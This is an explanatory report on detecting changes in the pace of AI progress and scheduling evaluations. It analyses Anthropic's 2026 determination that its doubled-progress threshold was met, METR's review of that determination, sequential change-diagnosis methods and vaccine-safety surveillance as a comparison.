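Several methods learn the rates of change while choosing what to re-test. UCWhittle, from *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022), counts the changes seen so far, assumes the most favourable rates consistent with those counts, and computes indices from them. *Restless-UCB, an Efficient and Low-complexity Algorithm for Online Restless Bandits* (Wang, Huang and Lui, 2020) explores first and then commits to a policy, with regret that grows as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. Both methods assume that the rates stay fixed,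 but a regime shift may make changes more frequent.

*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) lets the rates drift. Its method uses only recent data and widens its margin of error by how far the rates could have moved in that time. In a simulation with ten options and one choice at a time, the method's regret was 957, compared with 6,528 for UCWhittle. The simulation ran for 2,500 steps, or 208 years of monthly decisions.

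The method needs a lot of data. With four two-state areas and ten yearly episodes, its margin of error for an area's monthly rate is still about 85 percentage points either way after a dozen observations, at 95% confidence and before any allowance for drift. The method also has to observe every option's state after each step, including options it did not choose, but an evaluator sees only the areas it tests. *Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Episodic Restless Bandit Problems* (2019) allows for unseen states but assumes that the whole system returns to its starting point after each episode, and AI capabilities do not reset in this way.

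For now, evaluators would have to take the rates from expert judgement. They also need to set a maximum gap between tests. Otherwise, an area whose assumed rate is too low may never reach the top of the list, and evaluators would never get the evidence to correct the rate.

### Shared causes and missed changes

Whittle's method treats the options as independent, but one general improvement, such as better planning over long tasks, can affect biology, cybersecurity and autonomy together. Suppose the 5% and 15% rates above include a 4% chance each month of a general advance that changes both biology and cybersecurity. If neither has been tested for two months, the probability that biology has changed is about 10%. Finding a change in cybersecurity raises it to 30%, and finding none lowers it to 2%.

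A cheap cybersecurity test therefore also provides information about biology, but the ordinary index does not include the value of that information. Niño-Mora's review mentions an extension in which a single shared process governs the rewards of all options. A simpler precaution is to raise the estimated probability of change in every area when one area changes or a general capability index starts rising faster. Several areas may then need tests in the same month, so the evaluator needs staff or outside contractors in reserve.

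The example also assumes that a test always finds a change. If biology tests catch only 80% of changes, a clean result after six months lowers the probability of a change from 26% to about 7%, instead of zero. After a clean result from a perfect test, the probability would take about six weeks to climb to that level, so the next test should come sooner when tests are imperfect. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (2016) studies options whose true state the decision-maker sees only through noisy signals. For two-state options, it proves an approximate form of indexability if the decision-maker gives little enough weight to the future.

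### Use in AI evaluation

No published AI-evaluation programme appears to schedule its tests with restless bandits. The closest work uses ordinary bandits. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) asked how to divide a limited number of trials among 70 scenarios for an AI airline agent. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action, and replayed 824 recorded trials. Their method repeatedly drew a random failure rate for each scenario from the range that was plausible given the results so far, multiplied it by the impact score, and chose the scenario with the highest product.

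With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect hindsight could have found. Dividing the trials equally found 25%. A much simpler rule, which mostly chose the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%. Most of the gain therefore came from taking impact and past failures into account, which an evaluator can do without sophisticated statistics.

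The method also cut the share of trials spent on scenarios where the agent never failed from 34% to 2.8%. This had no downside because the agent's failure rates were fixed. If an evaluator applied the same method to successive generations of models, it would rarely re-test areas where earlier models had not failed, and could miss the first model to fail in one of them.

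## Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its AI was improving twice as fast as before. The company had defined the condition in advance, published several estimates as evidence came in, and let METR check them, so the case is a good test of change detection for a real safety rule. METR dates the start of the faster pace to October 2025. Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November 2026, about 13 months later.

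### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research and development. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that:

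- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate;
- the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher productivity in general;
- progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

The new pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

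Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which together make training 9 times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still grows threefold in the example, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She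 notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

These numbers depend on a very simple model, but they show how to interpret a staff survey. Under the same model, if everyone worked twice as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

The policy does not name an index of overall AI capabilities. In practice, Anthropic and METR have relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses Epoch's method but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot recompute it.

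### A definition that kept changing

In March 2025, Anthropic separated its threshold for dramatic acceleration from its threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. It rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it changed how it would judge whether models had reached the automated-research threshold. The company called the update mostly clarification, but said that this part included some substantive changes to better fit its original intent.

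In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that the company's progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the trend in model scores has not changed. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here progress might simply continue at the same rate, with AI's growing help offsetting the growing difficulty.

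That is a sensible limit for this threshold, but it leaves out a real regime shift, in which AI replaces people as the source of progress while the pace stays the same. A safety rule that relies on human researchers understanding how each new model came about could then fail, and neither AECI nor the threshold would detect the change.

Anthropic revised the definition twice within five months of the February rewrite, while measurements were approaching the threshold. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and there is no sign that it changed the wording to avoid a result. Still, an estimate from April and one from November apply to slightly different definitions, and the July revision made the threshold harder to meet.

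### April: one high score

The first strong signal came in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic then calculated the slope ratio, the new pace divided by the old. The result was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the company placed the break. A simplified calculation shows why the date matters so much. If the new line branches off from the old one *T* years before the release and has to pass through a score 5.8 points above the old line, then

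slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × *T*).

A break six months before the release gives a ratio of about 1.85, and a break seven weeks before it gives about 4.2. The same score could therefore reflect a rate of progress that has not quite doubled or one that has quadrupled. It is also possible that the slope has not changed and Mythos Preview was a one-off jump.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to support a jump. It scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. That follows the usual method, but Opus models had been the company's best before Mythos Preview, and this one had improved at the old pace. If better research methods had been speeding up progress on all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its score suggested that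 the gain was specific to Mythos Preview, perhaps because the company had put more resources into training it.

These data gave Anthropic good reason to run more tests, but not to declare the threshold met. In the earlier example, telling a doubled slope from a jump took four quarterly releases, and in April the company had one. Anthropic was also not yet examining this kind of change closely, as METR (2026) pointed out in its May review of the company's February risk report.

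### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic still considered the risk from automated research "low" but was less confident because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Its case for safety had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

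Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

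To put METR's point in numbers, there was a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded two if the 1.97 estimate was about as uncertain as METR's own later estimate. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a far smaller chance, and could not have known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

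METR responded to the August report on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

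### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but Lorica notes that METR staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

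METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the slope of AECI:

| Analysis | Slope ratio since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
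| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but assumes that METR's main method is right. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the method, and it extends much further down than the confidence interval. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9 would mean the pace has nearly tripled. Since the policy specifies neither the index nor the method, a reader could defend either conclusion.

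The estimate had also risen as more data came in. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and a slope ratio of about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model. METR's figure of 1.9 includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. This makes it less likely that it chose its methods to find one.

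The policy also doesn't state how sure Anthropic must be that progress has doubled. METR's confidence interval, taken at face value, implies a chance of a little under 40% that the true ratio exceeds two. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how harmful a missed shift would be compared with a needless response. If a missed shift is ten times as harmful, Anthropic should act under the cost-ratio rule once the chance passes 9%. With data this noisy, that happens when the estimated ratio reaches about 1.6. A company that wanted to be 95% sure would have to wait for an estimate of about 2.6.

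Anthropic should have responded well before November under the first standard, and perhaps in April, when even the lower of its two slope ratios was 1.86. It could have waited through another year of doubled progress under the second standard.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state where they depended on hidden evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

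### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

The simplest alternative to a doubled pace is that Mythos Preview brought a one-off jump and progress then continued at the old rate. dprkay's replotting of METR's graph suggests that the jump could also have been followed by a smaller increase in slope, to 1.63 times the old one. The next table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be under each account, assuming an old slope of 13.6 points a year. The values are illustrative and were not fitted to data.

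| Account | Gap in April 2026 | Gap in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview, old slope afterwards | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| The same jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 5.8 points | 10.1 points |
| 1.9 times the old slope since October 2025, no jump | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |

In April, the three accounts predicted almost the same score, so no statistical method could have distinguished them from Mythos Preview's score alone. By October, the scores predicted by a doubled pace and a pure jump differ by more than 6 points. If AECI scores are about as noisy as Epoch's, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a few high scores are enough to reject the pure jump.

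Those scores came from Anthropic's newer internal models, which is why Mowshowitz rejects the pure-jump explanation. The scores are the best evidence that the slope changed, but the public could not see them as they came in.

The internal models are much less useful for distinguishing a doubled slope from a jump plus a milder increase, because the two accounts differ by only about 2 points in October, no more than the noise in a single score. The distinction matters because a lasting pace of 1.63 times the old one is below the threshold. But the policy defines doubling by the total progress made in a year, and a jump adds to that total. In the table, the second account gives 1.74 years' worth of progress at the old pace between October 2025 and October 2026. A somewhat larger jump would bring the total to two years' worth without a lasting doubling of the slope. Only the third condition,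 that the trend should lead to still more acceleration, keeps a large one-off jump from counting.

### What caused the faster pace

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement very uncertain. Much of its reasoning is hidden, but it says that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when progress first sped up. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, does not explain the change.

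Another explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic came late to training models to reason, which sped up progress across the industry from 2024. On this account, the company was catching up after October 2025 with a gain that OpenAI had already made, and AI researchers need not have contributed much.

This objection matters because the result depends on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year for the first nine months of METR's baseline period and by 17 points a year for the other ten. The average is 13.7 points a year. A new pace of 26 points a year is then 1.9 times the average, but only 1.5 times the faster rate. The policy compares the new pace with the fastest sustained rate, so 1.5 would be the right figure if the faster stretch lasted for three generations of models.

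METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes all developers, which gives some support to nostalgebraist. Other companies' gains from reasoning training came earlier and are already part of that baseline, so catching up by Anthropic should raise the ratio much less. However, a ratio of 1.4 still leaves some acceleration to explain, and the ratio would also fall if Anthropic had really doubled its pace and the other companies had not.

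METR offers two interpretations of its own. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case rivals' scores overstate how good the best models were before October 2025, and 1.4 is too low. Few models have results on both Anthropic's internal benchmarks and the public ones, so any comparison between companies on AECI is fragile, and the data do not show which interpretation is better.

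Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training also fits the start of the acceleration better than its continuation, because a company that adopts an existing method late should gain quickly at first and then return to its rivals' pace. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 and that AI matters more now is consistent with late adoption contributing first and AI contributing later. If AI's share is growing, Anthropic should keep pulling away from its old trend through 2027, but if it was catching up, its pace should fall back. More releases should therefore make the two explanations easier to distinguish.

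The policy requires only that AI *plausibly* be a substantial cause, and a share of 80%, or even 50%, meets that condition. The double baseline is harder to satisfy. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the remaining 20% would still have made the pace 1.18 times the old one, so progress is only 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With AI's share at 80%, the measured slope ratio would have to be about 2.7 for both comparisons to show a doubling. Under this strict reading, the observed data fall well short, and the threshold can be met only by relying on what the company expects next.

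The condition that acceleration should continue also depends on expectations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. In Cotra's model, one source of resistance is that easier ideas run out, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to hold the new pace. For progress to speed up further, AI's contribution has to grow even faster.

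### From a risk factor to a determination

Anthropic disclosed its decision in filings for its share offering. The 26 October version contained no claim about the threshold. In an amended version on 2 November, the company wrote that by its internal estimates it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic stated in the amended filing that no current model had crossed the threshold, and admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

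The admission is consistent with the statistics, because benchmark trends lag behind the research and it takes several models to confirm a new slope. Even a company with complete access to its own data faces this delay. The 13 months from October 2025 to the determination are close to the time needed in the quarterly example, about a year, to tell a doubled slope from a jump. Thirteen months at 1.9 times the old pace produce nearly a year's worth of extra progress.

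Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company filed a second amendment stating that it had determined the threshold was met. According to the explanation quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the determination rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

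Anthropic went from saying on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying on 10 November that it had "met" it. METR published its assessment between those dates, but Anthropic probably already knew the findings, because it had the right to redact the text before publication. The estimate of 1.9 doesn't explain the change either, since it is below two. Anthropic appears to have revised its judgement about future progress more than its assessment of past progress.

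Allowing an expected doubling to count is good design for a rule like this, because a forecast can give the warning earlier. Waiting for an observed ratio clearly above two would have added the rest of the detection delay to the time the company needs to prepare. But outsiders cannot check a forecast, especially one about models that only the company has seen. Whoever writes the forecast therefore largely controls when the warning comes, and could delay it as easily as bring it forward.

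Ghosts in the Machine repeats a caution from the news site TechCrunch that a share prospectus serves as both disclosure and marketing. A company has a legal reason to warn investors about a risk like this one, but it may also benefit when they hear that its AI is speeding up its own development. METR had no shares to sell, so its separate estimate is important even with its redactions.

### What the determination required

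Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers fewer obligations than a reader would expect from its name. In version 3.0, Anthropic had already replaced its earlier pause commitments with ones that depend on what competitors do.

| Response | What the policy provides |
|---|---|
| Discuss the threshold in a risk report | Required, but the normal schedule of every three to six months still applies |
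| Full external review of a risk report | Required if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and has significant redactions |
| Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, stronger alignment tests | Planned, largely as public goals rather than hard commitments |
| Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Recommended for the whole industry; binding on Anthropic only in certain competitive situations |
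| Delay in development and deployment | Required as needed to meet the safety standard in those situations |

Anthropic has to delay in two competitive situations. In the first, it has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

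Both conditions require confidence about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, which is hard to get for the same reasons that outsiders could not see Anthropic's acceleration. If the evidence is unclear, neither duty to delay applies, so a company can meet the threshold and have no obligation to slow down because it is unsure how far ahead it is.

On a literal reading, the policy also allowed Anthropic to meet the threshold without having a released model that would trigger external review. That review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its decision on future models, and had said only the day before that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. The duties to delay are broader, because they also cover a model that the company will soon develop.

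On 30 November, Anthropic paused general releases, which the determination alone did not require. The policy requires the company to hold back a release only if one of the two competitive situations applies and its protections still fall short. It leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and the company had written that it would strongly consider doing so.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that month by Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants. His proposals include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He argues for slowing AI development but calls halting it infeasible and undesirable.

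A pause in releases is much narrower than a pause in development. The acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which can continue while new models stay inside the company. The pause reduces users' exposure to untested abilities, but development can continue at the pace that met the threshold. Progress also becomes harder to track from outside, because a detector that uses only public models could wrongly register the pause as a slowdown in development.

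The rule has not changed since the determination. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. The policy's test for dramatic acceleration has no level above doubled progress, so going from twice the old pace to four times would not cross another speed threshold. The remaining marker is the point at which Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff.

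## From an alarm to a revised rule

An alarm shows that recent scores no longer fit the baseline, but not why. The reason determines which part of a safety rule has to change. For example, a faulty test requires new tests, while a lasting change in slope requires a shorter testing interval.

### Diagnosing the change

The quickest check is for a measurement fault. Testers can run a few older models on the current tests within days, and if those scores have moved too, the test has probably changed. Telling a jump from a slope change takes longer because reviewers must wait for more releases. Reviewers need records that only the developer has to find a new source of ability, such as how much computing power the developer used in training and in answering. Even with those records, the cause may stay uncertain, as in the dispute over what sped up Anthropic's research.

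Statisticians call the general problem sequential change diagnosis. The analyst lists the possible changes in advance, and the procedure has to detect a change quickly and identify which one occurred, while limiting false alarms and wrong identifications. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2022) describes procedures for this.

As before, evidence that something has changed builds up at a rate of *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) per result. If *f*₂ is the distribution that the closest rival explanation predicts, evidence about which change it was builds up at a rate of *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₂). If the analyst tolerates a probability β of choosing the wrong explanation, diagnosis takes roughly

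log(1/β) / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₂)

results. Rival explanations often resemble each other more than either resembles the baseline, so diagnosis often takes longer than detection.

In the earlier example with quarterly releases, a doubled slope puts the first new model 3.5 points above the baseline. A one-off jump of 3.5 points would produce the same score, so the first release can't distinguish the two. Their predictions differ by 3.5 points at the second release and 7 at the third, which brings the total evidence to 1.5 units and then 7.7. A 5% chance of error requires log 20, or 3.0 units. The alarm therefore comes at the second release, but telling a doubled slope from a jump takes until the third, or the fourth if nobody knows how large a jump to expect.

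Data from before a change can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Warner and Fellouris show that many procedures use these data to identify the type of change, which can make misidentification very likely unless the change comes soon after monitoring starts. For example, an analyst may need to tell a shift of one standard deviation from a shift of two. A typical month at the old baseline is closer to the smaller shift and adds 1.5 units of evidence for it. If the comparison includes a year of such months, the smaller shift starts with an 18-unit lead. After a real shift of two standard deviations, each new month reduces that lead by only 0.5 units on average, so the wrong explanation stays ahead for about three years.

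Their remedy is to restart each comparison at an estimate of the change point. An analyst who includes months before the change when estimating the new pace of AI progress makes a similar mistake, and will underestimate the acceleration.

The analyst can raise the alarm before the diagnosis is ready. Warner and Fellouris mention a two-stage method that first detects a change and then runs a separate test to identify it. *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis* (2007) instead adds a penalty for wrong identification to the usual penalties for delay and false alarms, and minimises the total. If the first response would be the same under every explanation, a wrong identification does little harm at that stage, and the company should respond before it knows the cause.

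### A graded response

More testing is the first step, because it takes few resources and helps whether the cause is a faulty test, a jump or a faster trend. If the extra tests do not show that the alarm was false, the company can add temporary measures that it can undo, such as limiting access to the new model. An outside reviewer then checks the diagnosis, and the company or regulator revises the part of the rule whose assumption has failed.

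Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension start automatically when certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear. Automatic measures avoid a debate at the worst moment, but Xavier synthesizes other work and does not test whether the measures help.

Temporary measures need an end date, or they may become permanent by neglect. The date also has to leave enough time to tell a jump from a faster trend. With quarterly releases, a measure that lapses after 90 days will end after about one more release, which is too little data to tell the two apart. A limit of four releases or one year, whichever comes first, would provide more data.

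| Failed assumption | Evidence | Interim measure | Part of the rule to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests still measure ability | Older models score differently on the new tests, or new models pass nearly everything | Treat scores near the ceiling as minimums and add harder tests | The named tests and their versions |
| No single release can use up the safety buffer | One large gain, after which scores run parallel to the old trend | Apply the next level of safeguards to the new model | The size of the buffer and the safeguards |
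| Progress keeps its old pace | The gap above the old trend keeps growing over about four releases | Halve the testing interval | The testing interval |
| Ability comes from training compute | Scores rise although training compute does not | Test models below the compute threshold, with generous computing power for answering | The metric |
| Public models show how far AI has advanced | Internal models score well above released ones | Require test results for internal models | Which models the rule covers |
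| Every model above the threshold is near the frontier | Many covered models are far behind the best | Grant exemptions case by case | The level of the threshold |

It also helps if other companies and governments know the planned response in advance. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to invest jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly where the danger point lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies file their plans before a crisis, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A regulator could then see, for example, that two companies each expect the other to slow down first.

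After a confirmed shift, the detector needs a new baseline. If the pace has doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and the baseline is still 14, the alarm will never stop, and nobody will notice the next change. But estimating a new baseline takes time. In the quarterly example, the standard error of the new slope is 3.6 points a year after four releases, about three times as large as after eight. During the second year, the company should therefore treat its baseline as provisional and rely more on scheduled reviews.

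Resetting the baseline can also make each acceleration look normal, which is why Anterola and colleagues fix theirs to one period. Suppose a rule requires stronger measures when progress reaches twice the baseline, and the company resets that baseline from 14 to 28 points a year. A later rise to 50 would not trigger the rule because it is only 1.8 times the new baseline, even though it is 3.6 times the pace the company designed its safeguards for. The company can avoid this by using the updated baseline in the detector and keeping the old one in the rule until someone shows that the safeguards work at the new pace.

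### From signal to new advice in vaccine monitoring

US health officials have diagnosed a sequential alarm and changed national advice as a result. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, reported that it covered 9.2 million people a year and updated its data every week.

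Earlier failures had shown the harm late detection can do. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts that more than 500,000 US infants received a rotavirus vaccine before its maker withdrew it. Studies found that the vaccine raised the risk of a dangerous bowel obstruction more than twentyfold in the two weeks after vaccination.

The Datalink team first used a sequential test that required them to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, and that choice could reverse the result. Suppose they expect 100 adverse events after vaccination and observe 120. The evidence score for a 20% increase in risk is +1.9, but the score for a doubling is −16.8, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. A team testing only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was safe.

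The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If μ is the number of adverse events expected so far and *c* is the larger number observed, the score is

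(μ − *c*) + *c* log(*c*/μ).

If *c* is no larger than μ, the score is zero. The team raises a signal when the score reaches a threshold set to keep the chance of any false signal at 5% over the whole period. For surveillance that ends at 20 expected events, the threshold is 3.63. If 10 events were expected so far, 19 observed events give a score of 3.2 and 20 give 3.9, so the twentieth event triggers the signal.

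MaxSPRT works like the generalised likelihood ratio, except that it does not search for a change point. Any extra risk would begin with the vaccine, so the team knows when the change would have started.

The formula can trigger a signal after a single early event. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events before a signal works better for a vaccine that doubles the risk. In the example above, this requirement raises the chance of detecting the risk from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait from 6.96 to 6.62 expected events, because giving up very early signals allows a lower alarm level later. Silva and Kulldorff conclude that analysts should still run the test whenever new data arrive.

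#### The MMRV signal

In September 2005, the Food and Drug Administration licensed the MMRV vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) with one injection instead of the two previously needed. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC, preferred the combined vaccine. But *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine* (Marin, Broder and colleagues) reports that in trials before the licence, 21.5% of young children had a fever after MMRV, compared with 14.9% after separate injections. Fever can cause seizures in small children, so the CDC and the manufacturer, Merck, each planned a study of that risk.

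Klein, Fireman and colleagues (2010) describe the monitoring in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. Starting in 2007, the Datalink team compared the number of seizures within 42 days of vaccination with the number expected from 2000–2006 records. MaxSPRT produced a signal based on about 43,000 doses given up to August 2007.

To look for the cause, the team scanned the dates and found that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, when fever after a measles vaccine is most common. Staff checked the diagnoses against medical records and compared 43,353 children who had received MMRV with 314,599 who had received separate injections at the same visit. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* gives rates of nine febrile seizures per 10,000 MMRV vaccinations and four per 10,000 for separate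 injections. After adjustment for age and influenza season, the odds of a seizure were 2.3 times as high with MMRV, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 3.2. Merck's interim data also gave a ratio of 2.3, but the interval of 0.6 to 9.0 was too wide for those data to settle the question alone.

On 27 February 2008, about six months after the last doses that contributed to the signal, ACIP withdrew its preference for MMRV and recommended a work group to study the evidence. It did not ban the vaccine or advise against it. This was easy to do because separate injections were available and MMRV was already scarce for manufacturing reasons.

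The final decision came in June 2009, 16 months later. By then the Datalink study included 83,107 children vaccinated with MMRV, and Klein and colleagues estimated one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. The work group had also asked for data on second doses, which neither study had set out to examine. Among 84,653 children aged 4 to 6 who received MMRV in the Datalink, there was one febrile seizure in the risk period. The CDC therefore recommended separate injections for a first dose before the age of four, unless the parents preferred MMRV. ACIP generally preferred the combined vaccine again for second doses and older children. The interim advice had treated all these children alike, and the follow-up data showed that it was too weak for the youngest and too cautious for the rest.

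#### Nine spurious signals

Yih and colleagues report ten signals in three years of vaccine monitoring. Nine were spurious, and the exception was the signal for MMRV. The team monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each, or 25 to 35 comparisons. At a 5% false-signal rate per comparison, chance would have produced only one or two spurious signals. Yih and colleagues also blame inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and poor comparison groups.

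In an early trial run on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced. The difference came from a rise over time in recorded seizures, which Davis attributes mostly to better data collection by the health plans. After the team corrected for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. If most false alarms about AI progress also come from the measurements, raising the alarm threshold will remove few of them, and a quick check of the tests will remove more.

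The Datalink team had far better data for such checks than anyone has for AI. It could compare children who received MMRV with hundreds of thousands of similar children who did not, while AI researchers have no comparison group without the suspected cause of an acceleration. Based on the rates in the first follow-up, the children who received MMRV had an estimated 39 febrile seizures, compared with about 17 had they received separate injections. The AI data since September 2024 include only 13 record-setting reasoning models. The definition of a seizure also stayed much the same, whereas AI benchmarks become less useful over time and developers can train for them.

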